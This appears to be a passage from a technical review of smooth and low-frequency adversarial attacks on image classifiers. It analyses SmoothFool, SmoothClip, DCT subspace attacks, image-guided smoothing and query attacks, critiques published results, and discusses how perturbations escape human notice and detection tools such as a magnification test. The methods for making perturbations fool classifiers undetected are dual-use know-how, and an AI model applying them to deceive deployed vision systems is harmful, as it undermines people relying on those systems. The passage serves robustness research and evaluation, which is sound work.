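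### Optimising only low-frequency coefficients

The subspace method stores the perturbation as a small block of DCT coefficients, sets all others to zero and applies the inverse transform to get the pixels. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) show in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* that the gradient for the block can be computed by taking the DCT of the ordinary pixel gradient and dropping the high-frequency coefficients. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* uses an equivalent method that applies a frequency mask to the perturbation inside the loss. Applying the mask more than once has the same effect as applying it once.

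It matters, however, that the mask is applied only to the perturbation. Kouni and colleagues describe a general form in which the mask is applied to the whole attacked image, x + r. The gradient is then computed for a filtered image that the attacker never intends to submit.

Guo and colleagues tested how much the restriction costs. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small successful perturbation by minimising a weighted sum of its size and a classification loss, on 224 × 224 colour images:

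| Frequencies kept in each direction | Values to optimise | Mean squared error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 0.0000278 | 100% |
| Lowest 1/8 | 2,352 | 0.0000694 | 100% |
| Lowest 1/16 | 588 | 0.000161 | 95.5% |
| Lowest 1/32 | 147 | 0.000156 | 56.0% |

With the lowest eighth, the squared error is 2.5 times as large, so the L2 norm is about 1.6 times as large. On a linear model, confining the perturbation to coefficients that hold a share s of the gradient's energy multiplies the smallest successful norm by 1/√s. This suggests that about 40% of the gradient's energy lies in 1.6% of the coefficients, though the estimate is rough because the networks are not linear and the table gives averages. If the energy were spread evenly, the norm would have increased eightfold. The error in the last row is slightly lower than in the row above, presumably because the average covers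 only the images on which the attack succeeded.

*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* compared equal numbers of coefficients from the low, middle and high frequencies and from random positions, on images 299 pixels wide. The low frequencies gave the highest success rate in every setting, so having fewer values to optimise does not by itself explain their success.

The subspace method offers the strongest guarantee, because the perturbation has no energy outside the chosen block until clipping or rounding adds some. However, its abrupt cutoff excludes perturbations with even a little energy just above it. When testing a model, a subspace attack is suitable for checking a claim about a specific frequency band, while a penalty is better for finding the best tradeoff between perturbation size and roughness. Gradient filtering is the easiest method to add to an existing iterative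 attack.

### SmoothFool

SmoothFool, by Dabouei and colleagues, is a filtering attack that aims for a small L2 norm and has no size limit set in advance. It assumes that the boundary between two classes is nearly flat close to the image. The attacker chooses a low-pass filter g and repeats these steps:

1. Run DeepFool on the current image x. DeepFool treats the network as linear, moves the image to the nearest boundary predicted by that approximation, and continues until the label changes. Call the resulting point x_p.
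2. Compute the boundary normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary at x_p. It is w = ∇f_b(x_p) − ∇f_a(x_p), where f_a and f_b are the network's scores for the original class and the new one.
3. Filter the normal to get w̃ = g∗w.
4. Rescale it so that the image reaches the flat approximation of the boundary: r = [wᵀ(x_p − x) / wᵀw̃] w̃.
5. Adjust r so that all pixel values stay between 0 and 1, and add it to the image.
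6. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, return to step 1 with the new image.

Multiplying the formula in step 4 by wᵀ gives wᵀr = wᵀ(x_p − x), so r moves the image exactly as far towards the boundary as DeepFool's perturbation did. But r is longer, and may move the image out of the region where the boundary is flat, so one round is often not enough.

The formula divides by wᵀw̃, so it fails if the filtered normal is perpendicular to the original. With a Gaussian filter the product is positive for almost any w, but it can be very small when w consists mostly of fine detail. The perturbation then becomes large and pushes many pixels out of range.

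Each round adds a smooth perturbation, and their sum stays fairly smooth. The square root of Ω satisfies the triangle inequality, so after i rounds the roughness of the sum is at most i² times the highest roughness of any single round. Dabouei and colleagues also advise making the blur used in the attack wider than the blur used to measure roughness. They used widths of 2 pixels and 1 pixel, respectively, in their main comparison.

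SmoothFool presents the choice of g as a substitute for choosing λ in a penalised problem. The exact solution to that problem uses the filter with response 1/(1 + λ(1 − H)²), up to a rescaling of λ. A Gaussian has a different response, so even on a flat boundary SmoothFool's perturbation is generally not the smallest for its roughness. However, it takes little computation and needs no search for λ.

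### An example with four pixels

In a small example, an image has four pixels in a row that wraps around, so the last is a neighbour of the first. A linear classifier with weights w = (3, −1, 3, −1) gives the image a score f(x) = −0.4. The label changes when the score passes zero, so the perturbation r must satisfy wᵀr = 0.4 to reach the boundary, and any slight excess changes the label.

The smallest perturbation is a multiple of w. Since wᵀw = 20, the multiple is 0.4/20 = 0.02, which gives (0.06, −0.02, 0.06, −0.02) with an L2 norm of 0.089. This perturbation is a constant of 0.02 plus an alternation of ±0.04. The kernel (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) removes the alternation and leaves the constant unchanged, so the normalised roughness is 0.04²/(0.02² + 0.04²) = 0.8.

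SmoothFool first filters w. The result is ½ · 3 + ¼ · (−1) + ¼ · (−1) = 1 at the first pixel and also 1 at the other three. Since wᵀw̃ = 4, the rescaling factor is 0.4/4 = 0.1. The smooth perturbation is therefore 0.1 at every pixel, with a norm of 0.2 and a roughness of 0.

The smooth perturbation is 2.24 times as long as the smallest one. For any linear classifier this ratio is

‖w‖ ‖w̃‖ / (wᵀw̃) = 1 / cos θ

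where θ is the angle between w and its filtered version, here about 63 degrees. The price of smoothness therefore depends on how much the filter turns the normal. If w is already smooth, filtering hardly turns it and the price is close to nothing.

A penalty gives a perturbation in between. Minimising ‖r‖² + 9Ω(r) shrinks the alternation in w from ±2 to ±0.2 and produces roughly (0.086, 0.057, 0.086, 0.057). The result has a norm of 0.146 and a normalised roughness of 0.038, so in this example the attacker gets most of the smoothness with little more than half of the extra length.

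### Keeping pixel values in range

Most attacks clip each pixel separately when its value falls below 0 or above 1. This makes a smooth perturbation rough again, because one pixel changes while its neighbours do not. Dabouei and colleagues found this roughness at edges and in detailed areas of the image, where a very bright or very dark pixel may sit next to a moderate one.

Suppose the first of the four pixels has the value 0.95 and the others 0.5. Adding 0.1 to each pixel raises the first to 1.05, and clipping it to 1 reduces its change to 0.05. The perturbation is now (0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), with a normalised roughness of 0.029, and the score reaches only −0.15.

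SmoothFool instead uses SmoothClip, which spreads the correction over neighboring pixels. SmoothClip marks the pixels above the valid range, blurs this mask with the attack's filter g, multiplies it by the largest excess and a step size, and subtracts the result from the perturbation. It repeats this until every pixel is valid, and treats values below 0 in the same way.

In the example, the mask is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the kernel spreads it to (½, ¼, 0, ¼). With a step size of 1, the first correction is 0.05 times the spread mask, or (0.025, 0.0125, 0, 0.0125). The excess halves in each round, and the perturbation approaches (0.05, 0.075, 0.1, 0.075). Its roughness is 0.013, and the score reaches −0.1.

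Neither version has reached the boundary, so the attack has to continue. The table shows the patterns the two versions approach after repeated steps.

| Perturbation | Pixel changes | L2 norm | Normalised roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.06, −0.02, 0.06, −0.02 | 0.089 | 0.8 |
| Penalty with λ = 9 | 0.086, 0.057, 0.086, 0.057 | 0.146 | 0.038 |
| Filtered normal | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
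| First pixel near 1, ordinary clipping | 0.05, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.436 | 0.079 |
| First pixel near 1, SmoothClip | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.1 | 0.212 | 0.028 |

Only the last two rows account for the upper limit on the first pixel. In those rows, SmoothClip gives a perturbation half as long and about a third as rough.

SmoothClip can be slow if implemented exactly as published. A Gaussian blur of 10 pixels reduces an isolated mark in a two-dimensional mask to about 0.0016 at its centre. With the step size of 0.1 that Dabouei and colleagues used on ImageNet, the excess at a single stray pixel would take more than 4,000 rounds to halve. The excess shrinks faster where many stray pixels are close together, because their blurred marks add up. Rescaling the blurred mask or limiting the number of rounds would help.

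### Results on undefended networks

Dabouei and colleagues attacked two networks trained on MNIST, two on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet, and measured success only on images that the network had classified correctly. They increased the standard deviation of the Gaussian filter g and recorded the widest blur that still achieved a given success rate, taking the lowest value among the networks tested.

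| Dataset | Image width in pixels | Widest blur with 100% success | Widest blur with 20% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 | 4.1 | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 8.4 | 124.4 |
| ImageNet | usually 224 | 19.3 | 165.3 |

The attack's success rate on MNIST drops sharply soon after it starts to fall. On the two photograph datasets it declines gradually, and a substantial share of images remains vulnerable to patterns with hardly any variation. On CIFAR-10, the attack still fooled the network on half of the images at a blur of 32.8 pixels, about the width of the image. Dabouei and colleagues describe this as adding a constant to each colour channel, which is only approximately true because a Gaussian of that width still falls to 64% of its peak over 31 pixels.

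These results show that very smooth adversarial perturbations exist, at least for these networks, but not that they are small. Dabouei and colleagues report that the perturbation's norm grows with the blur, as the formula 1/cos θ predicts, and the attack limits the norm only by keeping pixel values in the valid range.

Some classes are much easier to attack than others. With a blur of 100 pixels on CIFAR-10, SmoothFool changed the label of 52.1% of birds but only 6.5% of automobiles on the network VGG-F. On ResNet-18, dogs were the most vulnerable class at 52.7%, and automobiles were again the least vulnerable at 2.2%. The ranking also depends on the blur. On VGG-F, the attack succeeded on every cat at 20 pixels but on only 43.7% of cats at 100 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so chance could explain differences of a few points but not differences this large. Automobiles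 may be harder to attack because they come in many colours and a network learns to ignore colour shifts, though nobody has tested this here. An average over only a few classes could be very misleading.

The comparison with a penalty attack looks one-sided. Dabouei and colleagues chose the penalty attack's λ to make its perturbations as smooth as possible. The results for VGG16 on ImageNet, with SmoothFool at a blur of 2 pixels except in the last row, were:

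| | DeepFool | Penalty attack | SmoothFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | over 99.9% | 57.8% | over 99.9% |
| Normalised roughness | 0.871 | 0.358 | 0.051 |
| Average L2 norm | 0.25 | 4.90 | 0.58 |
| Seconds per image | 0.41 | 24.53 | 0.55 to 1.13 (blurs of 1 to 20 pixels) |

SmoothFool was better in every respect, but the penalty attack was probably weak. Its objective has no term for the size of the perturbation and rewards a higher loss even after the label has changed, which would explain the large norm. The attack also used gradient descent with an initial step size of 0.001 that halved every 100 iterations. If the steps were plain multiples of the gradient, they would add up to at most 0.2 times the largest gradient. This may be too little for images that the network classifies confidently, where the gradient of the loss is small. The comparison supports SmoothFool as an efficient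 method, but gives little evidence of what a well-tuned penalty could do.

The published version of the paper claims that SmoothFool is at least 20 times faster than the penalty attack. This holds on CIFAR-10 and, within rounding, on ImageNet. On MNIST with the widest blur, SmoothFool took 0.43 and 0.47 seconds and the penalty attack took 1.43 and 1.94, so SmoothFool was only three to four times faster.

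A bigger discrepancy concerns the size of the perturbations. Dabouei and colleagues write that smooth perturbations are only 1.8 times as large as DeepFool's across all datasets. But in their CIFAR-10 results, the average norm rises from 0.19 for DeepFool to 1.60 for smooth perturbations on VGG-F, and from 0.21 to 1.60 on ResNet-18, which is about eightfold. The average ratio over the other seven networks is 1.8, so the claim may leave out CIFAR-10.

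The small CIFAR-10 norms for DeepFool are also doubtful. With the filter used here, Ω cannot exceed the perturbation's total energy. DeepFool's average Ω on VGG-F was 0.288, so the average energy was at least 0.288 and the root-mean-square norm at least 0.54. An average norm of 0.19 is possible only if a few perturbations were far larger than the rest. Otherwise one of the columns contains an error, and the true increase would be closer to threefold. A normal that looked like white noise would give about a 3.5-fold increase at this blur, by the formula 1/cos θ.

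### Why smoothness cannot strengthen an ideal white-box attack

Under equal conditions, a perfect search for a smooth perturbation cannot beat a perfect search for an unconstrained one. Papers sometimes report that a smooth attack beats an unconstrained one on the same model, but this does not show that smooth perturbations are inherently stronger.

For a given image, model, size limit and criterion of success, let B be the set of all perturbations within the size limit that keep the pixels valid, and let S be the set of smooth perturbations in B. Any perturbation in S that fools the model is also in B, so an unconstrained attack could return it too. A perfect unconstrained attack therefore succeeds on every image where any smooth attack succeeds, and its success rate is at least as high. Likewise, the smallest successful perturbation overall cannot be larger than the smallest successful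 smooth one.

When a smooth white-box attack finds smaller perturbations than an unconstrained one, the unconstrained search has missed better solutions. For example, Zhang and colleagues attacked InceptionV3 on 1,000 ImageNet images. The Carlini–Wagner attack's perturbations had an average L2 norm of 4.91, while those of their smooth version averaged 3.00, with the same success rate of 99%. They call this surprising because they expected an extra constraint to make the attack perform worse. But in the same experiment, an ordinary L2 version of PGD succeeded on every image with an average norm of 1.80, so the Carlini–Wagner search had missed much smaller perturbations. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is due to how its optimiser, Adam, handles the penalty on perturbation size.

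Their smoothing matrix is invertible, so every perturbation r, however rough, comes from some hidden pattern z. Both attacks therefore minimise the same objective over the same set, and the smoothing changes only the path of the search. At the ImageNet setting, it weakens the roughest patterns by a factor of up to about 670 before normalisation, which makes them hard to reach. The improvement from 4.91 to 3.00 thus comes from better optimisation.

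Zhang and colleagues also smoothed the gradient in PGD, which already searched well without smoothing. As expected, the average norm on InceptionV3 rose, from 1.80 to 2.10, and the success rate fell from 100% to 96%. On MNIST the norm nearly doubled, from 1.71 to 3.36. They attribute the MNIST increase to flat black and white areas, where the smoothed gradient has little in common with the original.

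The benefit of restricting an attack to low frequencies can also depend on the number of iterations. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* compared low-frequency and unconstrained attacks on an adversarially trained network. When the attacker wanted any wrong label, the low-frequency attack had a higher success rate after one step but not after ten. When the attacker wanted a particular label, which is harder, the low-frequency attack was still ahead after ten steps. On an ordinarily trained network, the unconstrained attack was better throughout. The restriction can therefore help when computing time is short but hinder a longer search.

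The argument holds only if both attacks target the same model under the same size limit. It does not apply when the attacker computes a perturbation on one model and uses it on another, because the best perturbation for the first model may not be the best for the second. It also does not apply when the attacker ignores a defence in front of the model, because the search then optimises for the undefended model. A comparison between SmoothFool and an attack with a fixed size limit is valid only if the tester discards the smooth perturbations that exceed that limit.

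In a white-box test, a smooth attack can show that robustness has been overestimated. If it fools the model on images where the unconstrained attack did not, the tester should count those images as failures of the model and restart the unconstrained attack from the smooth perturbations. The restarted attack cannot do worse than those perturbations if it keeps the best result it has found.

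## Making a smooth perturbation hard to see

Smoothing a perturbation removes its grain, but people may still notice a tint, a shadow or a blotch. A smooth pattern can be easier to see than noise of the same magnitude, because the eye is bad at picking up very fine detail.

### What the eye can detect

Vision researchers measure how much contrast an observer needs to detect a striped pattern on a uniform background. They give the pattern's frequency in cycles per degree of visual angle, which accounts for viewing distance. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the eye is most sensitive to brightness patterns at 2 to 4 cycles per degree and less sensitive to lower and higher frequencies.

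At 60 pixels per degree, roughly the resolution of a high-definition television watched from three times its height, a 224-pixel image covers 3.7 degrees. The finest pattern it can hold has 30 cycles per degree, far above the range the eye sees best, which is about 7 to 15 cycles across the image, or 2 to 4 per degree. The lowest eighth of the DCT frequencies, which Guo and colleagues used for their attack, ends at 13.5 cycles across the image, or 3.6 per degree. Restricting a perturbation to those frequencies therefore moves it from frequencies the eye sees poorly into the range it sees best.

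Even smoother patterns fall below the range of spatial frequencies that people see best and may be harder to see, but this depends on how large the image appears. A wave with a period of 112 pixels has 0.5 cycles per degree at full size and 2.1 in a thumbnail a quarter as wide, so a faint pattern could become more visible when the image shrinks.

Texture in the image also hides changes, an effect called contrast masking. Once the background pattern is strong enough to see, an added pattern needs more contrast to be detectable. A broad blotch shows first on a clear sky or a plain wall, which has little texture to mask it. Hammou and colleagues also describe contrast constancy, the finding that patterns far above the detection threshold look about equally strong at all frequencies. Fine noise is therefore harder to see than a smooth pattern mainly when both are faint.

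*Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (Deng and Karam, 2020) builds a model of detection thresholds into an attack. It divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and limits each of the 64 DCT coefficients to twice the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can perceive. In pixel values, the strictest limit is an amplitude of about 1.4 grey levels, for straight stripes with a period of 5.3 pixels, and the loosest is about 17, for the finest diagonal pattern. A uniform limit of 16 grey levels would keep the diagonal pattern within its limit but let the stripes reach more than eleven times theirs.

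These limits are less informative about very smooth patterns. A pattern that varies slowly relative to the size of a block mostly changes the block's average, and the threshold model does not cover the coefficient for that average. Deng and Karam use the threshold of the next frequency instead, which gives 4.3 grey levels.

### Equal norm does not mean equal visibility

*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, by Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, reports the effect for actual attacks. On images 299 pixels wide, they judged perturbations confined to the 128 or fewer lowest DCT frequencies in each direction to be perceptible at an L-infinity limit of 16/255. They called unconstrained perturbations imperceptible at that limit and even at 32/255. The 128 lowest frequencies include waves with a period of less than 5 pixels, so a perturbation can be noticeable without being extremely smooth.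 The noticeable perturbations did not change what the pictures showed, and a standing woman, for example, was still recognizable.

Sharma and colleagues based these judgements on example images, not a panel of raters. The difference between smooth and noisy patterns agrees with the vision research, but calling noise at 32/255 imperceptible seems generous. That level is almost twice the loosest of Deng and Karam's limits, so the noise would probably be visible on a flat background.

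An L-infinity limit therefore does not hold visibility constant. If a smooth attack fools a model more often than a noisy one at 16/255, the result is valid evidence about the model's robustness within that limit, but it does not show that smoothing helps an attacker whose attack must go unnoticed. To test that, one would have to shrink the smooth perturbation until people notice it no more often than the noisy one, and then compare success rates.

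Sharma and colleagues also suggest that a defender who cares only about imperceptible changes could rely on the image's low frequencies and skip adversarial training. This would work only if low-frequency perturbations that are too faint to see rarely fool the model. Experiments at 16/255 cannot show whether this is true, because the perturbations are visible at that size.

### Smoothing guided by the image

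Zhang and colleagues require the perturbation to vary slowly across flat areas of the source image but let it change abruptly at outlines, as the image itself does. The result resembles a slight change in the brightness of whole objects. They compare this to digital watermarking, which hides a signal in textures and contours because changes to flat areas are easy to notice. They also show a photograph that looks unnatural after an earlier attack added a very smooth pattern without regard to the image's content.

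Their method starts from the graph described earlier, in which neighbouring pixels of similar colour have a large weight. Let W be the matrix of these weights and D the diagonal matrix of each pixel's total weight, and define V = D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2). Given a rough pattern z, the smoothed pattern r is the one that minimises

α rᵀ(I − V)r + (1 − α)‖r − z‖²

where I is the identity matrix. The first part is the graph measure of roughness in matrix form, and the second keeps r close to z. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Setting the derivative to zero gives

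(I − αV) r = (1 − α) z

This system always has exactly one solution. Zhang and colleagues then divide each pixel of r by the value that the same smoothing would give that pixel in a constant pattern of ones, so that constant patterns pass through unchanged.

A row of four pixels with z = (3, 1, −2, 0) and α = 0.95 is enough to show the effect of the source image. In the first case, the source image is flat and each pair of neighbours has weight 1. In the second, an outline between the second and third pixels reduces the weight of that pair to 0.

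| Source image | Smoothed pattern | Jump between pixels 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.57, 0.41, 0.20, 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Outline in the middle | 2.03, 1.97, −1.03, −0.97 | 3.00 |

On the flat image the smoothing nearly removes the jump. With an outline, it evens out each side separately and leaves the jump intact.

Zhang and colleagues used α = 0.95 for MNIST digits and α = 0.997 for ImageNet photographs. If each pixel has four equally weighted neighbours, a pixel's influence in a flat area of the image fades over about 2 pixels at α = 0.95 and about 9 pixels at α = 0.997.

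The attack optimises a hidden pattern, the latent variable z, and smooths it at every step. A pixel clipped at pure black or white no longer responds to the classification loss and could get stuck, but as a side effect of the smoothing, changes to its neighbours can bring it back into range.

Solving the system takes the most computation. For 28-pixel digits, Zhang and colleagues invert the matrix once and reuse the inverse. For a photograph 299 pixels wide, the inverse would have about 8 billion entries, so they use the conjugate gradient method, which approaches the solution step by step and only needs to multiply the matrix by a vector. Each multiplication is fast because a pixel has non-zero weights only with its near neighbours. Information travels one neighbour further per step, and they run 50 steps. Even so, the attack took 205 seconds per image against InceptionV3, compared with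 47 for the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack, though they had not tried to make the code fast.

### What the smoothing achieved

On InceptionV3, smoothing reduced the average L2 norm of the Carlini–Wagner attack's perturbations only because the original search was poor, and ordinary PGD found even smaller perturbations. The same happened on ResNetV2-50, another ImageNet network, where the average norm was 9.84 without smoothing, 5.99 with smoothing and 3.63 for PGD.

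The journal version of the paper (2020) measures visibility with a computed score called most apparent distortion (MAD), in which lower values mean a less visible change. Zhang and colleagues chose it because it had agreed best with a panel of viewers in an earlier comparison of fifteen such measures. The smoothed attack had a lower MAD score than the Carlini–Wagner attack on 93% of the ImageNet images. Most of the exceptions had scores below 0.1, where both changes are nearly invisible.

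This comparison does not separate shape from size. The smoothed perturbations were on average 39% smaller, and a smaller change would be harder to see whatever its shape. Better evidence comes from a few example images on which the smoothed perturbation was larger than the Carlini–Wagner one but still had the lower score. Comparing with PGD over the whole dataset would have been a harder test, because PGD's perturbations were even smaller than the smoothed ones.

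Smoothing did worse against defended versions of InceptionV3. Each cell below gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average L2 norm of the successful perturbations. In the transfer columns, the attacker computed the perturbation on the ordinary network.

| Attack | White-box, ordinary network | White-box, adversarially trained | Transfer to network behind a bilateral filter | Transfer to adversarially trained network |
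|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% (1.80) | 100% (3.89) | 100% (5.14) | 12% (10.26) |
| Smoothed PGD | 96% (2.10) | 69% (7.86) | 95% (5.13) | 1% (10.17) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99% (4.91) | 95% (6.43) | 82% (4.75) | 2% (10.21) |
| Smoothed Carlini–Wagner | 99% (3.00) | 75% (6.22) | 68% (2.91) | 1% (4.63) |

The smoothed attack's 75% success rate against the adversarially trained network is only weak evidence that the network is robust. PGD fooled the network on every image with a smaller average norm, so the smoothed attack missed perturbations that exist. The adversarial training was also weak by design, because it used images from a one-step attack. On MNIST, by contrast, the smoothed version of the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded more often than the original against an adversarially trained network, on 99% of digits compared with 93%.

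The 1% in the last column is little evidence about the effect of smoothness, because every attack almost always failed there, including the ones with norms above 10. A tester who ran only the smoothed attack might have concluded that the defence stops smooth perturbations in particular.

With the bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, the smoothed attack succeeded on 67% of images and the Carlini–Wagner attack on 50%, if only perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 5 are counted. When larger norms were allowed, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded more often than the smoothed attack, but Zhang and colleagues note that perturbations of that size leave clearly visible artefacts.

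### The magnification test

People can easily miss a faint perturbation at normal contrast, so Zhang and colleagues also built a tool that exaggerates it. The tool needs only the suspect image x, not the original, and computes

mag(x) = (x − μ) / (βσ + (1 − β)s)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation around each pixel, s is the standard deviation of the whole image, and β is 0.8. Subtracting μ leaves the local detail. In a flat area σ is close to zero, so the tool amplifies detail there up to five times as much as in an area where σ equals s. In the published example, the magnified images reveal the patterns of several common attacks, but the image from the smoothed Carlini–Wagner attack looks like the magnified original.

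However, the test can miss smooth perturbations because the tool subtracts most of them before magnifying what remains. The tool computes μ with a bilateral filter that has a standard deviation of 5 pixels, and in a flat area this filter acts much like a Gaussian blur. There, μ contains almost none of a wave with a period of 8 pixels, so the subtraction leaves the wave nearly intact. For a wave with a period of 64 pixels, μ contains 89% of the amplitude and the subtraction leaves only 11%. To look for smooth patterns, a tester would need a much wider filter or, better, the original image for comparison.

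More generally, Zhang and colleagues point out that an algorithm might still find statistical traces of the attack even if a person cannot tell the magnified images apart. A perturbation therefore needs separate tests for whether people can see it and whether software can detect it.

### Hiding the change in high frequencies

Several later attacks try to make the perturbation invisible by concentrating it in the high frequencies instead of smoothing it. *DASH* (2025) describes two of them. SSAH, the attack on semantic similarity mentioned earlier, penalises changes to the low frequencies. AdvDrop removes fine detail whose loss people are unlikely to notice. This makes the image smoother, but the perturbation, the difference between the new image and the original, consists of high frequencies. *NumbOD* (2024), an attack on object detectors, rewards differences in the high frequencies and penalises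 them in the low ones, partly to make the attack stealthier.

Deng and Karam compared frequency bands using universal perturbations computed on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested on 50,000 others. In their example image, the low-frequency perturbation caused colour artefacts on the ground, while the middle- and high-frequency perturbations produced textures that were harder to notice. The middle band also changed the most labels, and combining it with the high band raised the share of labels changed to 91.7%. But the middle band contains 44 of the 64 coefficients and the other two have 10 each, so its higher success rate may be partly due to its size.

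These results suggest that an attacker who hides a perturbation from people by moving it into high frequencies loses the resistance to blurring and compression that made smooth patterns attractive. Image-guided smoothing is a compromise that keeps flat areas free of grain and puts sharp changes where the image already has edges.

### Computed measures of visibility

A visibility measure could replace human viewers if it responded to frequency and masking as people do. Hammou and colleagues tested 34 measures on artificial patterns with known human thresholds. They gave each measure an alignment score, based on the correlation between its output and how far a pattern lies above or below the threshold. A perfect score is 1.

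| Measure | Detecting patterns on a uniform background | Detecting patterns in noise |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR, based on squared pixel differences | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| SSIM | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM with several scales | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet version) | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| MAD | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.89 | 0.57 |

SSIM, one of the most common measures in this literature, compares local brightness, contrast and structure. It responds most strongly to high frequencies, so it will tend to rate a smooth perturbation as better hidden than it is. PSNR, like the L2 norm, treats all frequencies alike. Perceptual colour distance probably has the same weakness, because Hammou and colleagues found that standard colour-difference formulas respond equally at all frequencies. *DASH* reports that the attack PerC-AL is based on this distance.

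LPIPS compares two images by the activations they produce inside a neural network. It models masking by texture very well without being trained to, but it is most sensitive to the wrong frequencies. On a flat background, where smooth perturbations are easiest to see, it did slightly worse than PSNR. *ColorVideoVDP* (2024) also notes that LPIPS became very popular despite underwhelming results on image-quality datasets.

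ColorVideoVDP models human sensitivity to brightness and colour patterns and accounts for viewing conditions. Its score of 0.89 overstates its advantage, since Hammou and colleagues took their reference thresholds from the same sensitivity model that ColorVideoVDP uses. None of the 34 measures reproduced contrast constancy, so all of them are doubtful for large, plainly visible perturbations. MAD's low scores also weaken the evidence from the 93% figure above.

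### Studies with human raters

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) reports the most careful test with people. Across six experiments, 346 participants each rated 50 real photographs and 50 attacked ones on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They saw each image singly, without the original for comparison, and had to pass checks of colour vision, comprehension and attention. Three of the attacks changed colours and three used image-generating diffusion models.

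| Attack | Method | Mean rating, attacked images | Mean rating, real images | Gap | Success against the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 14% |
| cAdv | Colour | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 31% |
| NCF | Colour | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 92% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 45% |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 8% |
| ACA | Diffusion | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 43% |

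Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether attacks were invisible. The test starts from the assumption that the average ratings of real and attacked images differ by more than a set margin, and an attack passes only if there is enough evidence to reject that assumption. A standard significance test can't show that an attack is invisible, because it may find no difference simply because there were too few raters. They set the margin at 0.2 points, based on how much the ratings of real images varied in simulated samples. No attack passed, and the smallest gap between the averages was more than five times the margin.

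SemanticAdv is the closest of the six to a smooth perturbation, because it shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image, like the colour-shift baseline in the SmoothFool experiments. Its gap of almost 2 points suggests that a broad change of colour is easy to notice, but this may not apply to the much smaller changes that SmoothFool needs. Fazlija and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network, which takes larger changes to fool than an ordinary one. They had also told participants about common kinds of image editing, which primed them to look for alterations. People who glance at a picture for other reasons would probably notice less.

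Fazlija and colleagues also checked 15 computed measures, including LPIPS, SSIM and MAD, against the average rating of each attacked image. TOPIQ, which is based on a neural network, did best overall. Its rank correlation with the ratings reached 0.46 for SemanticAdv, but rarely exceeded 0.3 and was close to zero for three of the attacks. Measures that compare whole sets of images did even worse, and a combined ranking based mainly on them put NCF first, although people found it the easiest to spot.

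### What evidence to ask for

To support a claim that a smooth perturbation is invisible, researchers need ratings from people who did not build the attack. These people must also rate unaltered images, and the researchers should set the equivalence margin before they collect the data. Cost is a weak reason to skip this, since Fazlija and colleagues estimate about £215 per attack for 50 participants.

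The raters have to see the same perturbations that produced the reported success rate. Otherwise a paper could take its success rate from a large perturbation and its example pictures from a small one. The paper should show raters a random sample of images and report separate results for those with large flat areas, because an average over all images could hide failures on them.

The report should also state the image's on-screen size in pixels per degree, the display's brightness, and whether viewers could zoom or see the original. Switching back and forth between the original and the altered image is the strictest test, but showing the altered image alone is closer to what a victim would see.

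If only computed scores are available, the reader should look for a measure that models how human sensitivity varies with spatial frequency, and check what viewing conditions were used with it. One way to test a measure is to add a low-frequency wave to a flat image, raise its amplitude until people just notice it, do the same with noise, and compare the two scores. They should be similar. If the wave scores much better than the noise, the measure will make smooth attacks look better hidden than they are.

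## Attacking through transfer or a limited number of queries

An attacker without access to the target model's gradients has to rely on queries or on transfer from another model. Smoothness can help with both. The evidence is fairly good for query attacks, but for transfer it depends heavily on the target and on the attack used for comparison.

### Why random search wastes queries

A query attack has to try different directions in which to change the image. In an image with n pixel values, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the model's gradient, and the absolute cosine of the angle between them averages about 0.8/√n. For a 224 × 224 colour image, n is 150,528 and this average is about 0.002. Nearly all of a random step therefore changes the image in ways that hardly affect the label.

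Guo and colleagues instead draw the random directions from the low DCT frequencies, filling the lowest-frequency coefficients with random numbers and setting the rest to zero. Keeping a share r = 1/8 of the frequencies along each image axis leaves 2,352 of the 150,528 coefficients, or one sixty-fourth.

Using fewer dimensions helps only if the low frequencies hold a disproportionate share of the gradient's energy. If that share is s, the average cosine grows by a factor of √(64s). For a white-noise gradient, s would be 1/64 and the attacker would gain nothing. The Carlini–Wagner results in the section on computing smooth perturbations suggested an s of about 0.4, which makes the cosine about five times as large. Guo and colleagues tested this directly by adding random noise to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. At equal L2 norm, low-frequency noise changed ResNet-50's label more often than ordinary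 pixel noise did, and r = 1/8 worked best.

### The boundary attack

The boundary attack needs only the model's final label. It starts from random noise that the model already misclassifies and works its way towards the original photograph. Each round has four steps:

1. Add random noise to the current image.
2. Move the result back to the same distance from the original.
3. Take a small step towards the original.
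4. Keep the new image only if the model still misclassifies it.

Guo and colleagues replaced the noise in step 1 with low-frequency noise. They counted the attack as successful once the L2 norm of the perturbation fell below 12.27, about the largest norm that an L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows at this image size. Over 1,000 images, the median number of queries fell from 4,020 to 1,128.

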